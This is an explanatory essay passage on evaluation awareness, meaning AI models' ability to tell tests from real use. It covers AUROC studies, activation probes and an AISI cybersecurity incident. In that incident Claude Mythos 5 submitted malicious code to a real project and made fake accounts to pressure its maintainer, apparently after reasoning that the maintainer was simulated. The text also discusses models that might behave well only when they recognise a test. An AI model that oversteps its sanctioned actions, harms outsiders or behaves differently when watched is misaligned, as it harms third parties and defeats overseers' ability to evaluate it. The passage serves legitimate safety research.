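Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their work.

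They reported AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of an AI carrying out tasks with software tools. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

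Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts to read, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the transcript seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested had the highest AUROC, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

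The method affects these numbers. Needham's group chose one set of questions because it performed well with GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set could understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which AI had written them. Every judge, whichever company had built it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. A model that appears to recognise tests may therefore be partly recognising a writing style.

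For a yes-or-no signal that is right with probability q in both tests and real use, AUROC equals q. All 12 models scored above 0.64, the point at which the AI in the first example starts to misbehave. They wouldn't necessarily misbehave, since the example assumes an AI that gains from doing so. AUROC also omits information that matters greatly to such an AI. The table applies the example's payoffs to three signals that all have an AUROC of 0.65.

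| Signal | AI's best strategy | Share of real uses in which it misbehaves | AI's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time in tests and in real use | Misbehave on "real use" | 65% | 0.01 |
| A mark on 30% of real uses and on no tests | Misbehave when it sees the mark | 30% | 0.15 |
| A mark on 30% of tests and on no real uses | Always behave well | 0% | 0 |

Only the first AI misbehaves in a test. The second is the dangerous case that Kovařík and colleagues describe, and the third has no reason to misbehave. For a safety analysis, knowing how often a model recognizes real use with certainty would be more useful than knowing its AUROC.

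Other researchers look for unprompted signs that a model recognises a test, such as remarks in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs in some evaluations of scheming. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason in writing make them less than 1% of the time, which is weak evidence of what they can recognise.

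A model's internal activity can also contain information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. This result doesn't show that the information affects what the models do.

### Information that a model has but doesn't act on

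*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. There is evidence that models sometimes do both. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the model's safety-related behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes work in which removing a model's written reasoning about being tested could make it take more covert actions.

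An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows the opposite pattern. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

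Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. It was right that it was in a test, but wrong that the maintainer was part of it. Because a case like this is both a test and real use, a modeller would need at least two hidden variables, one for whether somebody is testing the AI and another for whether its actions affect real people.

The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, which then serves as its memory. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without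 internet access. In separate runs, they asked it about the situation instead.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to usually answer that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If a system responds differently to two situations in any way, it can tell them apart, so they belong to different information sets. But a system may also treat two situations alike even though it can distinguish them. Mythos 5's answers changed with the added statements, so the information was available to it. The explicit instruction changed its actions, so it wasn't ignoring the summary while it worked. But the facts about the maintainer didn't change whether it attacked.

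However, a question may prompt a model to work out something it would not otherwise have considered. Among the runs in which models attacked, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. This is the same distinction between having access to information and using it that came up earlier with information links. An influence diagram based on access would include a link from "the maintainer is real" to Mythos 5's decision, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that an AI with this information would hold back.

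The experiment can't fully explain why the model didn't hold back. It might have acted as though the maintainer was simulated, or it might have given little weight to the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as the task went on, without evidence to support it.

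If the investigators are right, this is awkward for all the formal models of information discussed so far, which assume that an agent's beliefs depend on what it has observed. Here the AI's conclusion seems to depend partly on whether that conclusion would allow the task to continue. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from what the AI models wrote, and the investigators lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained them.

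Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

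### When good behaviour has two explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

A model's suspicions about its environment could raise or lower these figures. A model that believes its targets are simulated, for example, may attack because it expects no consequences. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its attack rate might be lower on the real internet. But OpenAI also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, so they don't prove that a model is in a simulation.

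A model that believes somebody is testing its conduct may hold back from attacking. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment. The later Claude models suspected such a test much more often. They may attack less because they are better aligned, or because they recognise the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which.

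In the first example, the strategies "always behave well" and "behave well on the signal 'test'" produce the same actions whenever the signal is "test", so only runs that the model takes for real use can distinguish them. Suppose a model behaves well in 100 independent runs but recognises 80 of them as tests. At 95% confidence, the other 20 runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14% when the model doesn't recognise a test. If it had recognised none of the 100, the limit would be 3%. Evaluators can't reliably count the recognised runs from what a model writes, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.
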